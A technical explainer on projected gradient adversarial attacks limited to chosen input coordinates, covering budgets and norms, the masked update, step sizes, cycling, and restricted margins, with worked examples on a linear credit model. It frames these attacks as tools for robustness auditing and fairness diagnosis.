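# Projected gradient attacks restricted to chosen input coordinates

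## Adversarial examples, budgets and projected gradient attacks

A projected gradient attack is a method for finding a small change to a machine-learning model's input that alters the model's prediction. In the ordinary form, the attacker may change every number in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application. In the restricted form, the attacker chooses some of the numbers beforehand and may change only those.

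Restricted attacks have a security use and a diagnostic one. Someone who tampers with a system fed by several sensors may have access to only one. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, describe a model with 500 input dimensions, where an adversary can probably change 50 of them. A model's owner or auditor can use restricted attacks for diagnosis. If a credit model changes its answer when only a few columns change, and those columns carry information about the applicant's age, then the answer depended on those columns, at least in that case. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, attacked models of tabular records this way, allowing changes only to columns statistically linked to a protected attribute such as age, sex or race.

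Each number in an input is a coordinate, and an input has d of them. The attacker may change only the k coordinates in the free set S. A restricted attack is a full attack, in which every coordinate is free, with a mask that keeps the changes outside S at zero.

### Scores, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score for each class, usually as probabilities that sum to one. A photograph might get 0.62 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.08 for "fox". The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The inputs for which the two highest scores tie make up the decision boundary, and the prediction changes when an input crosses it. For a linear model with two classes, the boundary is flat. For a neural network, it is a curved surface in d dimensions, and an input can be very near it in one direction and far from it in most others.

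An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the model gets wrong even though the perturbation δ, the vector of changes added to x, is small. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic study of such inputs, in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another network trained separately.

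### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways, and the choice will matter later. For example, an input with three coordinates might have the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.04.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04²: 0.05.
- The l0 norm is the number of coordinates that changed at all: 2.

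If the third coordinate also changes by 0.04, the l2 norm rises to about 0.064 and the l0 norm to 3, but the l-infinity norm stays at 0.04. Under an l-infinity limit, changing one more coordinate therefore doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The attacks described here use that limit. The budget ε is the largest amount by which any single free coordinate may change, so every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, and the allowed inputs fill a box of width 2ε around x.

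The size of a given ε depends on the units. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most image models work with those values divided by 255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets a stored value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget. The smallest change the file can hold is 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from that limit, arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences finer than the precision of its inputs.

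In a table, a change of 1 means something different in a column of euros than in a column of years. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.1 then allows a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000 and ages one of 12 years, the attacker may change an income by up to €2,000 and an age by up to 1.2 years. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) used budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations on records of network traffic and web addresses. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) scaled by each column's range instead and allowed changes of up to a thirtieth of it. For ages from 18 to 90, that is 2.4 years, twice what 0.1 standard deviations allows in the example above. Budgets from two studies are comparable only if both use the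 same scaling.

Yes/no columns pose a further difficulty. When half the records are "yes", the standard deviation is 0.5, so "no" (0) and "yes" (1) are two standard deviations apart. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations can move a value from 0 only to 0.05, which no real record contains. A small ε also doesn't guarantee that a change will go unnoticed. For photographs, the budget approximates what the eye can miss, but *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reader can easily spot an altered value in a table.

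### The gradient and the one-step attack

To find a harmful δ, the attacker needs to know which changes to the input increase the loss L, a number that grows as the model's scores fit the correct label worse. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. For the photograph above, the model gives the correct class, "cat", a probability of 0.62, so the loss is 0.48. If that probability fell to 0.39, the loss would rise to 0.94.

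Training computes how the loss changes with the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack computes how the loss changes with the input and keeps the weights fixed. This gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d slopes, one for each coordinate. A slope of 2 for some pixel means that raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all d slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

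Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into an attack that takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the slope is exactly zero. Discarding the sizes of the slopes is right under an l-infinity limit because the limit applies to each coordinate separately. Changing one coordinate by less than ε does not allow a larger change to another, so the attacker changes every coordinate by the full ε and needs to know only the direction of each change.

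Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. A linear model's score is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d plus a constant, and the best perturbation shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget ε of 8/255, the shift is 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. In a logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, this lowers a probability of 0.62 to 0.39 and changes the answer. Random noise of the same size per coordinate typically shifts the score by only 0.017, about 55 times less, because its effects mostly cancel.

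For logistic regression, the one-step attack is exact, since no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For neural networks, the attack is an approximation because it treats the loss as linear across the whole box. Even so, in 2014 it caused a small neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits at the same budget.

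### Many small steps

The gradient at x may be inaccurate even a short distance away because the loss curves. An attack can correct for this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this iterated attack the standard one.

1. Start from a random δ inside the box, or from δ = 0 in the simplest version.
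2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back into the box, which for an l-infinity limit just means cutting every entry off at ε or −ε. For images, also keep each pixel within its valid range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out, or stop early once the prediction has changed.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, the budget is ε = 0.10 and the step size is α = 0.04. The perturbation δ starts at zero, and the gradient's signs are (+, −) at the first two steps and (+, +) at the third. After two steps, δ is (0.08, −0.08). The third step moves it to (0.12, −0.04), which projection clips to (0.10, −0.04). The one-step attack would have moved straight to (0.10, −0.10), without accounting for the later sign change in the second coordinate.

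The attack is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. Random starts are used because climbing from a single point can end at a local peak that is lower than others nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much higher peaks. The conjecture rests on two image collections, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

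Their own figures show the gain over a single step. They trained a network on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of the untouched test images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and to 45.8% under 20 projected steps. The network and the budget were the same for both attacks, so the further drop of about ten points came entirely from a better search.

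Nearly a decade later, the method is still in everyday use. Khan and colleagues describe it as the standard reference attack for l-infinity robustness. Newer tools also include it. AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the public RobustBench ranking, has a version that shortens its steps as the search proceeds, according to *NERO-Net* (2026). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses typical settings of 20 steps of 0.25ε each from a random start, with three restarts, and keeps the worst outcome for each image. Twenty steps can cover a distance of 5ε, which is more than enough to cross a box 2ε wide.

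An attack on an undefended network usually needs only a few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The median number of steps to a misclassification was three. On adversarially trained networks, some images were misclassified only after thousands of steps, so a failed attack with few steps is weak evidence that no adversarial perturbation exists.

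### Two meanings of "success rate"

Studies report the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, but they do not all define success the same way. Wasif and colleagues count flips, meaning inputs for which the attack changes the model's predicted class, regardless of the true label. The success rate is therefore zero when the budget is zero.

Godfrey and colleagues, like Ben-Tov and colleagues, count errors against the true label over all inputs, including those the model misclassified before the attack. Their success rate at a budget of zero therefore equals the model's ordinary error rate. If a model is wrong on 24% of its test inputs, the success rate starts at 24%, and treating those errors as the effect of the attack overstates it. Doldo and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only images that the model originally classified correctly.

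The CIFAR-10 figures above show how much the counts can differ. With 45.8% accuracy under attack, the model misclassified 54.2% of the images, but it had already misclassified 12.7% before the attack. If those stayed wrong, the attack turned 41.5% of all images from right to wrong, or 47.5% of the images that had been right. These numbers don't give the exact flip rate, which lies between 41.5% and 54.2%, depending on how many of the already misclassified images moved from one wrong class to another.

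With two classes, as in many credit or medical models, the number of flipped predictions and the number of errors can move in opposite directions, because flipping a wrong prediction makes it right. Whether an attack tends to flip wrong predictions depends partly on the label in the loss. Wasif and colleagues compute the gradient against the model's own prediction, so their attack pushes wrong predictions towards a flip too, whereas an attack using the true label pushes them further from the correct class. Flips are the natural thing to count when testing whether a decision depends on certain columns, because both correct and incorrect decisions can depend on them.

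### Attackers with and without gradients

The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Rajhans and Khawarev compared three of the methods that such an attacker can use in place of computed gradients. ZOO makes a small change to one coordinate at a time and uses the resulting change in the loss to estimate the slope along that coordinate. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted class.

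Estimating slopes one by one takes d + 1 queries per gradient estimate, which is 49 for a table of 48 columns and 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Some models still require these estimates. The output of a collection of decision trees stays constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the projected gradient attack no direction to follow.

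A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it, and apply the resulting perturbation to the target. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 87.3% with no attack. Seven projected steps using the network's own gradients cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Seven steps using gradients from an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and gradients from a copy without adversarial training cut it only to 86.0%. An auditor who holds the model has good reason to use its gradients, since a low success rate without them may reflect only the attacker's limited knowledge of the model.

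## Restricting the attack to chosen coordinates

A restricted attack searches only the perturbations that meet two conditions, which Wasif and colleagues set out under the name subspace-constrained PGD:

- δᵢ = 0 for every coordinate i outside S
- |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i in S

With four coordinates and S = {1, 3}, the allowed perturbations form a square in which δ₁ and δ₃ range from −ε to ε while δ₂ and δ₄ stay at zero. Mądry and colleagues defined an attack as a search for the highest loss over a set of allowed perturbations, so a restricted attack can use the same search over a smaller set.

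The fixed coordinates still affect the result, because the model receives them along with the free ones. Suppose a credit model gives income more weight for self-employed applicants. An attack that may change only income can then flip the prediction for a self-employed applicant but fail on an applicant who is not self-employed and has the same income and score.

### The update, step by step

Each round begins like a round of the full attack: compute the gradient at x + δ, take its signs, multiply them by the step size α and add the result to δ. Three operations then return δ to the allowed region:

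1. Apply the mask: set every entry of δ outside S to zero.
2. Cut every free entry off at −ε or ε.
3. Where necessary, cut it off further so that xᵢ + δᵢ stays within the valid range of the data, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) apply the mask this way in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, setting the coordinates outside S to zero at each step. They use restricted attacks to check explanations that name the inputs most relevant to a prediction.

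An attacker can also mask the gradient instead of δ. If δ starts at zero, the result is the same, because entries outside S never receive a step. But if δ starts with random noise in all d entries, masking only the gradient leaves noise of up to ε outside S, and this may be what flips the prediction. Masking δ in every round removes that noise.

A step restricted by the mask takes about as long as a full one, because the backward pass normally computes all d slopes and the attack then discards those outside S.

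### Why the projection is exact and cheap

The mask and the two cuts together project δ onto the allowed region, moving it to the nearest allowed point. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the limits on one coordinate don't depend on the values of the others. The nearest point therefore has the nearest allowed value in each coordinate. That value is zero for coordinates outside S, while for those in S it is the current value if that lies within the limits and the closer limit otherwise. This takes a few comparisons per coordinate, which is negligible computation compared with a pass through a neural network.

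The valid data range can only narrow the limits set by the budget. A pixel at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by a full budget of 0.031 but rise by only 0.02. Because the original value is always valid, clipping first to the budget and then to the data range gives the same result as clipping once to the interval where they overlap. Wasif and colleagues define their attack without a data range, so it may give a column a value that no real record could contain.

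Other constraints apply to several coordinates jointly. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) describes an attack that clips each entry separately under an l-infinity limit but projects the whole perturbation under an l2 limit. Even the pixel range is harder to enforce when the perturbation is restricted to a subspace whose directions combine several coordinates, and *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that act on images, enforces the subspace, the budget and the pixel range together only approximately.

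Implementations also differ in how they enforce the l-infinity limit. In the appendix of Godfrey and colleagues, the projection shrinks the whole vector by a common factor whenever its largest entry exceeds ε. With ε = 0.10, clipping each entry turns (0.12, −0.04) into (0.10, −0.04), while rescaling turns it into (0.10, −0.033). Both results satisfy the limit, but rescaling unnecessarily shrinks the second coordinate, which was already within it.

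### An ordinary attack on a smaller model

An attack restricted to k of a model's d input coordinates is the same as a full attack on a smaller model with k input coordinates. The smaller model is the original with all other coordinates fixed at their values in the input under attack. Its gradient consists of the original gradient's entries for the k chosen coordinates, so both attacks take the same steps. Godfrey and colleagues run their attack this way, searching over k numbers and inserting them into the full input before each pass through the network.

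The general behaviour of projected gradient attacks therefore carries over, including local peaks and the need for enough steps, but specific measurements may not. Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks around an image had similar loss values, but they freed every pixel, and the same network's loss could behave quite differently with only five free coordinates. The fixed values also differ between inputs, so each input has its own smaller model.

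### A worked example

For example, a model might score an application as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0·x₄ plus a constant, approving it when the score is positive and refusing it when the score is negative. One applicant scores 0.9, which in a logistic regression is a 71% probability of approval. An attacker tries to turn this approval into a refusal using S = {1, 3}, ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, starting from δ = 0.

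The gradient of the cross-entropy loss against "approve" is about (−0.58, 0.29, −0.14, 0). Its signs are (−, +, −, 0), which the mask reduces to (−, 0, −, 0), so the first step sets δ to (−0.2, 0, −0.2, 0). The change in the first coordinate lowers the score by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the change in the third lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which brings the score to +0.4. The second step has the same signs and lowers the score by another 0.5, to −0.1, which changes the model's output from "approve" to "refuse".

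At ε = 0.3, the first step is the same. The second step would take both free entries to −0.4, but clipping limits them to −0.3, which leaves the score at +0.15. Further steps end at the same point.

With S = {2, 4} and ε = 0.4, the attack can raise x₂ by 0.4, which lowers the score by 0.4. The slope for x₄ is zero, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual convention that the sign of zero is zero. So x₄ does not change, and the score ends at +0.5.

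| Free set | ε | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Score after step 3 | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 0.4 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 | yes |
| {1, 3} | 0.3 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.15 | no |
| {2, 4} | 0.4 | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.50 | no |
| all four | 0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 | yes |

Because this model is linear, no other change within the same limits would lower the score further, so where the attack failed, no attack within those limits can succeed. For S = {1, 3}, the attack succeeds with any budget above 0.36, which is 0.9 divided by the sum of the two absolute weights.

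The data range can also change the outcome. If x₁ is 0.3 and can't go below zero, it can fall by only 0.3 even at ε = 0.4. The score then stops at +0.1, so the attack in the first row of the table, which succeeded without this limit, fails.

The final δ is a poor guide to which coordinates matter, because the sign step moves a coordinate with a tiny slope as far as one with a large slope. In the successful attack, x₁ and x₃ both moved by 0.4, but x₁ accounted for 0.8 of the drop in the score and x₃ for only 0.2.

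### Starting point, steps, loss and label

For a neural network, a failed attack can mean that no harmful change exists or that the search missed it. The settings of the search therefore affect the measured success rate. Four studies used these under an l-infinity limit:

| Study | Start | Steps | Step size | Label in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasif and colleagues | zero | 20 | ε/5 | model's own prediction |
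| Godfrey and colleagues | zero | 16 | depends on k | true label |
| Doldo and colleagues | zero | up to 1,000 | ε/4 | true label |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | random | 20 | ε/4 | true label |

An attack that starts from zero is easy to reproduce, but it can get stuck where the loss is flat. Suppose the example model also subtracts 5 points from the score for every unit by which x₄ exceeds 0.1, and the applicant's x₄ is 0. The slope for x₄ is still zero there, so an attack with S = {2, 4} that starts from zero never changes x₄, even though raising it by 0.4 would lower the score by 1.5 and easily flip the decision. A random start between −0.4 and 0.4 puts x₄ above 0.1 in 37.5% of cases, and the attack then finds the flip. With five random starts, the chance is about 90%. An attack on all coordinates might well have flipped the decision by changing the others, so random starts are probably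 more useful when few coordinates are free.

**Number of steps.** In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top, and measured how many of the correctly classified images survived attacks of ten and 200 steps. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% survived ten steps but only 8.4% survived 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and the survival rate at ten steps did not predict which ones would (rank correlation −0.006).

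A different quantity from the same ten-step attack did predict the loss. Huang and colleagues measure how far each attack reduces the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. They divide every quantity by the largest reduction that a linear approximation predicts. An image then survives if

λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0,

where λ is the original margin, κ is the amount by which a one-step attack falls short of the linear prediction, and ρ, which they call drift, is the further reduction that the iterated attack achieves beyond the single step. In the linear example with S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.3, the predicted reduction is 0.75, so λ is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. Both κ and ρ are zero, and the sum is 0.2, so the approval survives. In a curved model with the same λ and κ, a drift above 0.2 would flip it.

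Across the 42 networks, the median drift at ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of survival. The main experiments used full attacks under an l2 limit, and an l-infinity version gave a correlation of 0.819. Nobody seems to have tested this relationship on restricted attacks. An auditor can still check the drift with little compute, and a large drift after ten steps is a reason to run more.

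The timing of the success check also matters. Wasif and colleagues judge the perturbation left after the last step, whereas Doldo and colleagues stop at the first misclassification. If an attack causes a misclassification but a later step undoes it, the first method counts the attack as a failure. Checking after every step adds almost no computation, since the attack computes the model's scores anyway.

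For a linear model with two classes, using cross-entropy or the raw score as the loss gives the same gradient signs and therefore the same attack. With more classes the attacks can differ, because cross-entropy combines all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, while a margin loss focuses on the highest-scoring wrong class. The difference may be small in practice. Doldo and colleagues measured only marginal changes in robustness when they compared cross-entropy with a loss based on score differences.

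The choice between the true and the predicted label matters when the model is already wrong. If the model should have refused the applicant in the example, an attack on the true label with S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.4 raises the score to +1.9, while an attack on the predicted label lowers it to −0.1.

An attacker can also aim for a particular class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses the same formula for untargeted and targeted attacks, with a change of sign. The untargeted attack increases the loss for the true class, while the targeted attack decreases the loss for the desired class. With more than two classes, the choice of target can change which coordinates appear important. For a handwritten 7, Hsieh and colleagues found that the relevant pixels were at the upper left when the target was 9 and at the lower right when it was 2. In each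 case, those pixels would complete the target digit.

### Choosing the step size

An attack with T steps of size α can't move any coordinate further than Tα from where it started. In the example with S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.4, ten steps of 0.02 use only half of the budget. The score falls only to +0.4, so the attack fails even though the budget is large enough to flip the prediction. If α stays fixed as ε grows, the success rate levels off once ε exceeds Tα, which readers could mistake for robustness.

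Godfrey and colleagues ran into this problem with some standard step sizes: the perturbations stayed well inside the limit, so the effective budget was smaller than the stated one. They derived a step size that takes the number of free coordinates into account:

α = 2ε / (√T · q)

Here q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k. The derivation treats the sign of each step as a coin toss. After T tosses, a coordinate is typically about α√T from its starting point, and the furthest of k coordinates is about q times as far. Setting that distance equal to ε gives the formula without the factor of 2. The paper adds that factor as a precaution and calls the coin-toss assumption almost certainly false but useful.

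For 16 steps, the rule gives a step size of about 0.11ε when all 150,528 coordinates of a colour photograph are free, 0.21ε when 100 are free and 0.39ε when 10 are free. The rule assumes that k is fairly large; with two free coordinates, q is zero and the formula divides by zero.

Another weakness of the rule is that it ensures only that the furthest coordinate reaches the limit. If the signs behaved like coin tosses, a typical coordinate of the photograph would end up less than halfway there. In a nearly linear model the signs hardly change, so 16 steps of 0.11ε take every coordinate to its limit. With a small free set, it is simpler to choose α so that Tα is at least 2ε, which lets a coordinate cross the whole box. Wasif and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/5, which cover 4ε.

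### Attacks that go round in circles

Large steps can also fail, by overshooting. Suppose only one coordinate is free, the loss peaks at δ = 0.1, and the prediction flips only when δ is between 0.05 and 0.15. With a step size of α = 0.2, an attack that starts from zero jumps to 0.2, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the next step returns it to zero and the cycle repeats forever. With half the step size, it would reach the peak in one step.

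Doldo and colleagues often found such cycles when they attacked networks trained to resist attacks. With a fixed step size and no randomness after the start, the current δ determines every later step, so an attack that returns to an earlier point keeps repeating the same points. Many of the cycles alternated between two points on the surface of the box. Stopping at the first repeated point gave exactly the same measured accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It cut the steps by about 90% or more for eight of the twelve networks, but by less than 2% for two others.

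With few free coordinates, cycles are unavoidable. If the attack starts from zero with α = ε/4, each coordinate can take only nine values between −ε and ε. Three free coordinates have 729 possible combinations, so the attack must return to an earlier combination within 729 steps, and usually much sooner.

The example above cycles in the interior of the box, but Doldo and colleagues saw no such cycles. They suspect this is because nearly all of a high-dimensional box lies close to its surface. That reasoning doesn't extend to small free sets. If "close" means that at least one coordinate is in the outer tenth of its range, over 99.9% of the box is close to the surface with 100 coordinates, but only 41% with five. Interior cycles could therefore be more common in restricted attacks, though this is an extrapolation from experiments on whole images.

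An attacker who detects a cycle can restart from a random point or reduce the step size. In Doldo and colleagues' experiments, restarting lowered the measured accuracy of seven networks by at most about a third of a percentage point. An untuned version of the attack that adapts its step size did worse than the fixed-step attack on five of the seven. Both remedies might help more when only a few coordinates are free, and both are easy to try.

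### Similar attacks with a different meaning

A sparse attack also changes only part of the input, but it limits how many coordinates may change and chooses them separately for each input. Its success shows that some small set of coordinates is enough to flip the prediction, whereas a restricted attack tests whether a set chosen in advance is enough.

An adversarial patch is a block of pixels that the attacker can usually fill with any colours. In this notation, S is the block and ε is the whole pixel range, so only the valid data range limits the change. Patch designers often want a single pattern to work on many images and in many positions, whereas a restricted attack computes a new δ for each input.

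Other attacks replace hard limits with penalties. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) deals with inputs that must satisfy given constraints, which ordinary perturbations tend to violate. Its attack, C-PGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for every violated constraint, which discourages violations but does not prevent them.

Applying the same idea to a free set would favor movement within S without forbidding movement elsewhere. In the example with S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.3, the restricted attack stops at a score of +0.15. Suppose the attacker may now also change x₂, at a penalty of 0.5 per unit. Raising x₂ by 0.3 lowers the score by 0.3 and adds a penalty of only 0.15, so the attack raises x₂. The score falls to −0.15 and the prediction flips, which changing x₁ and x₃ alone could not achieve with the same ε. With a penalty above 1 per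 unit, the penalty for moving x₂ would exceed the reduction in score, and the attack would stay within S.

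## How success grows with the budget

In the credit example, the attack on S = {1, 3} needed a budget of 0.36. This is the applicant's restricted margin, the smallest budget at which a change confined to S flips the prediction. Every input has a restricted margin, and these margins determine how often a perfect attack succeeds at each budget.

### The restricted margin of a linear score

Take a two-class model with the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the coordinates and b is a constant. Let ‖w_S‖₁ stand for the sum of the absolute weights on the free coordinates. The restricted margin is then

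m_S(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w_S‖₁

To prove this, note that a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Coordinates outside S contribute nothing, and each free coordinate i contributes at most ε|wᵢ|, so

|w·δ| ≤ ε‖w_S‖₁

If ε‖w_S‖₁ is smaller than |s(x)|, the score can't reach zero and no allowed perturbation flips the prediction. If it is larger, the attacker can set every free entry to δᵢ = −ε · sign(s(x)) · sign(wᵢ). Every term then moves the score towards zero, the total shift is exactly ε‖w_S‖₁, and the score changes sign. The threshold between the two cases is ε = |s(x)| / ‖w_S‖₁.

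The credit model has weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 0, and the applicant's score is 0.9:

| Free set | Sum of absolute weights | Restricted margin |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| {2, 4}, the complement | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| all four | 3.5 | 0.257 |

For a linear score, the reciprocals of the margins for S and its complement add up to the reciprocal of the full attack's margin: 1/0.36 + 1/0.90 = 1/0.257. The margins for S and the full attack are therefore enough to calculate the complement's margin without running another attack, but this calculation doesn't work for a neural network.

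The sum of absolute weights appears because the budget is an l-infinity limit. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule, which it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997), that the margin is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the sum of absolute values, while the l2 norm is its own dual. Under an l2 limit, the margin for S = {1, 3} would be 0.9 divided by the square root of 2² + 0.5², or about 0.44.

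The formula also requires that every free coordinate can move by the full ε. If x₁ can fall by only 0.3, as in the earlier data-limit example, it can lower the score by only 0.6. The remaining 0.3 has to come from x₃, which must fall by 0.6, so the restricted margin rises from 0.36 to 0.6. If x₃ can't fall that far either, no budget flips the decision and the margin is infinite.

### More than two classes

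With several classes, the prediction c changes as soon as any rival class j overtakes it. If the scores are linear, the gap between the two is a linear score too, with weights w_c − w_j. The two-class formula therefore applies to each rival separately, and the smallest result is the margin:

m_S(x) = min over j ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖(w_c − w_j)_S‖₁

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derived this rule for full attacks. Its algorithm applies the rule to a neural network by replacing the weights with gradients, stepping to the nearest boundary of the resulting linear approximation, and repeating until the predicted class changes.

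As the budget grows, a less likely class can overtake the top class before the second most likely one does. The photograph in the first section had probabilities of 0.62 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.08 for "fox". The log-probability of "cat" is therefore 0.73 higher than that of "dog" and 2.05 higher than that of "fox". Suppose these gaps are linear in the input, and the absolute weight differences on S add up to 2 for "dog" and 10 for "fox". Then "fox" overtakes "cat" at a budget of 0.20, and "dog" does so at 0.36. With a different free set, "dog" might overtake first.

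### From margins to a success curve

A perfect attack finds a flip whenever one exists. If a tie counts as a flip, it succeeds on every input whose margin is at most ε:

success rate at ε = share of test inputs with m_S(x) ≤ ε

The attack's success rate, plotted against ε, is the cumulative distribution of the restricted margins. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying robustness as a function of the budget rather than at a single value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot the complement, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. When a study counts errors against the true label, inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack have a margin of zero.

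Suppose ten applicants have restricted margins of 0.03, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.24, 0.36, 0.50, 0.70, 1.10 and 1.50 for S = {1, 3}. Because the model is linear, their margins are 2.5 times as large for {2, 4} and 2.5/3.5 times as large for all four coordinates. Counting the margins below each budget gives three curves:

| ε | {1, 3} | {2, 4} | all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
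| 0.20 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.60 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The success rate in each column never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one allowed. For the same reason, adding coordinates to S can't lower the success rate. Both rules hold for any model, linear or not, provided the attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists.

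In practice, an attack can succeed less often when its budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, includes a network whose accuracy under attack was zero at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at ε = 255/255. The perturbations that worked at the smaller budget were still allowed at the larger one, but the search missed them. The same attack with a different loss function produced no such reversals. An attacker can also prevent reversals by keeping any successful perturbation from a smaller budget.

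### Proportional growth at small budgets

In the column for {1, 3}, the success rate is about 2ε at the first three budgets, where it is 10%, 20% and 40%. If the density of margins near zero is roughly constant at some value p, the share of margins below a small ε is about p·ε. Here p is about 2, because each interval of 0.1 near zero holds about a fifth of the applicants. At ε = 0.4 this rule would give 80%, but the actual rate is 60% because the density is lower at larger margins.

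The same argument works when the slopes differ between inputs, as they do in a neural network. For small ε, an input flips if the gap between its two highest scores is less than ε times the sum of the gap's absolute slopes on S. If the gaps have a constant density near zero and are unrelated to the slopes, the success rate is that density times ε times the average slope sum. The success rate of a restricted attack should therefore also grow linearly at first, but more slowly than the full attack's.

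In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues measured how the success of full attacks, which can change every input coordinate, grows with the budget ε. They fitted the resulting drop in accuracy to A·ε^B, where B = 1 means that the drop is proportional to the budget.

| Model | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| several ImageNet networks | one step | 0.9 to 1.1 |
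| 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 | one step | 0.99 |
| fully connected network on MNIST | one step | 1.2 |
| the same | 20 projected steps | 1.3 |
| the same | one step towards the least likely class | 2.3 |
| network trained on shuffled MNIST labels | one step | 1.2 |

Doubling the budget multiplies the drop by 1.9 when B is 0.9, by 2.5 when B is 1.3 and by 4.9 when B is 2.3. So the drop grew nearly in proportion to the budget across quite different networks, even one that had memorised random labels, but not for the attack that aimed at the least likely class.

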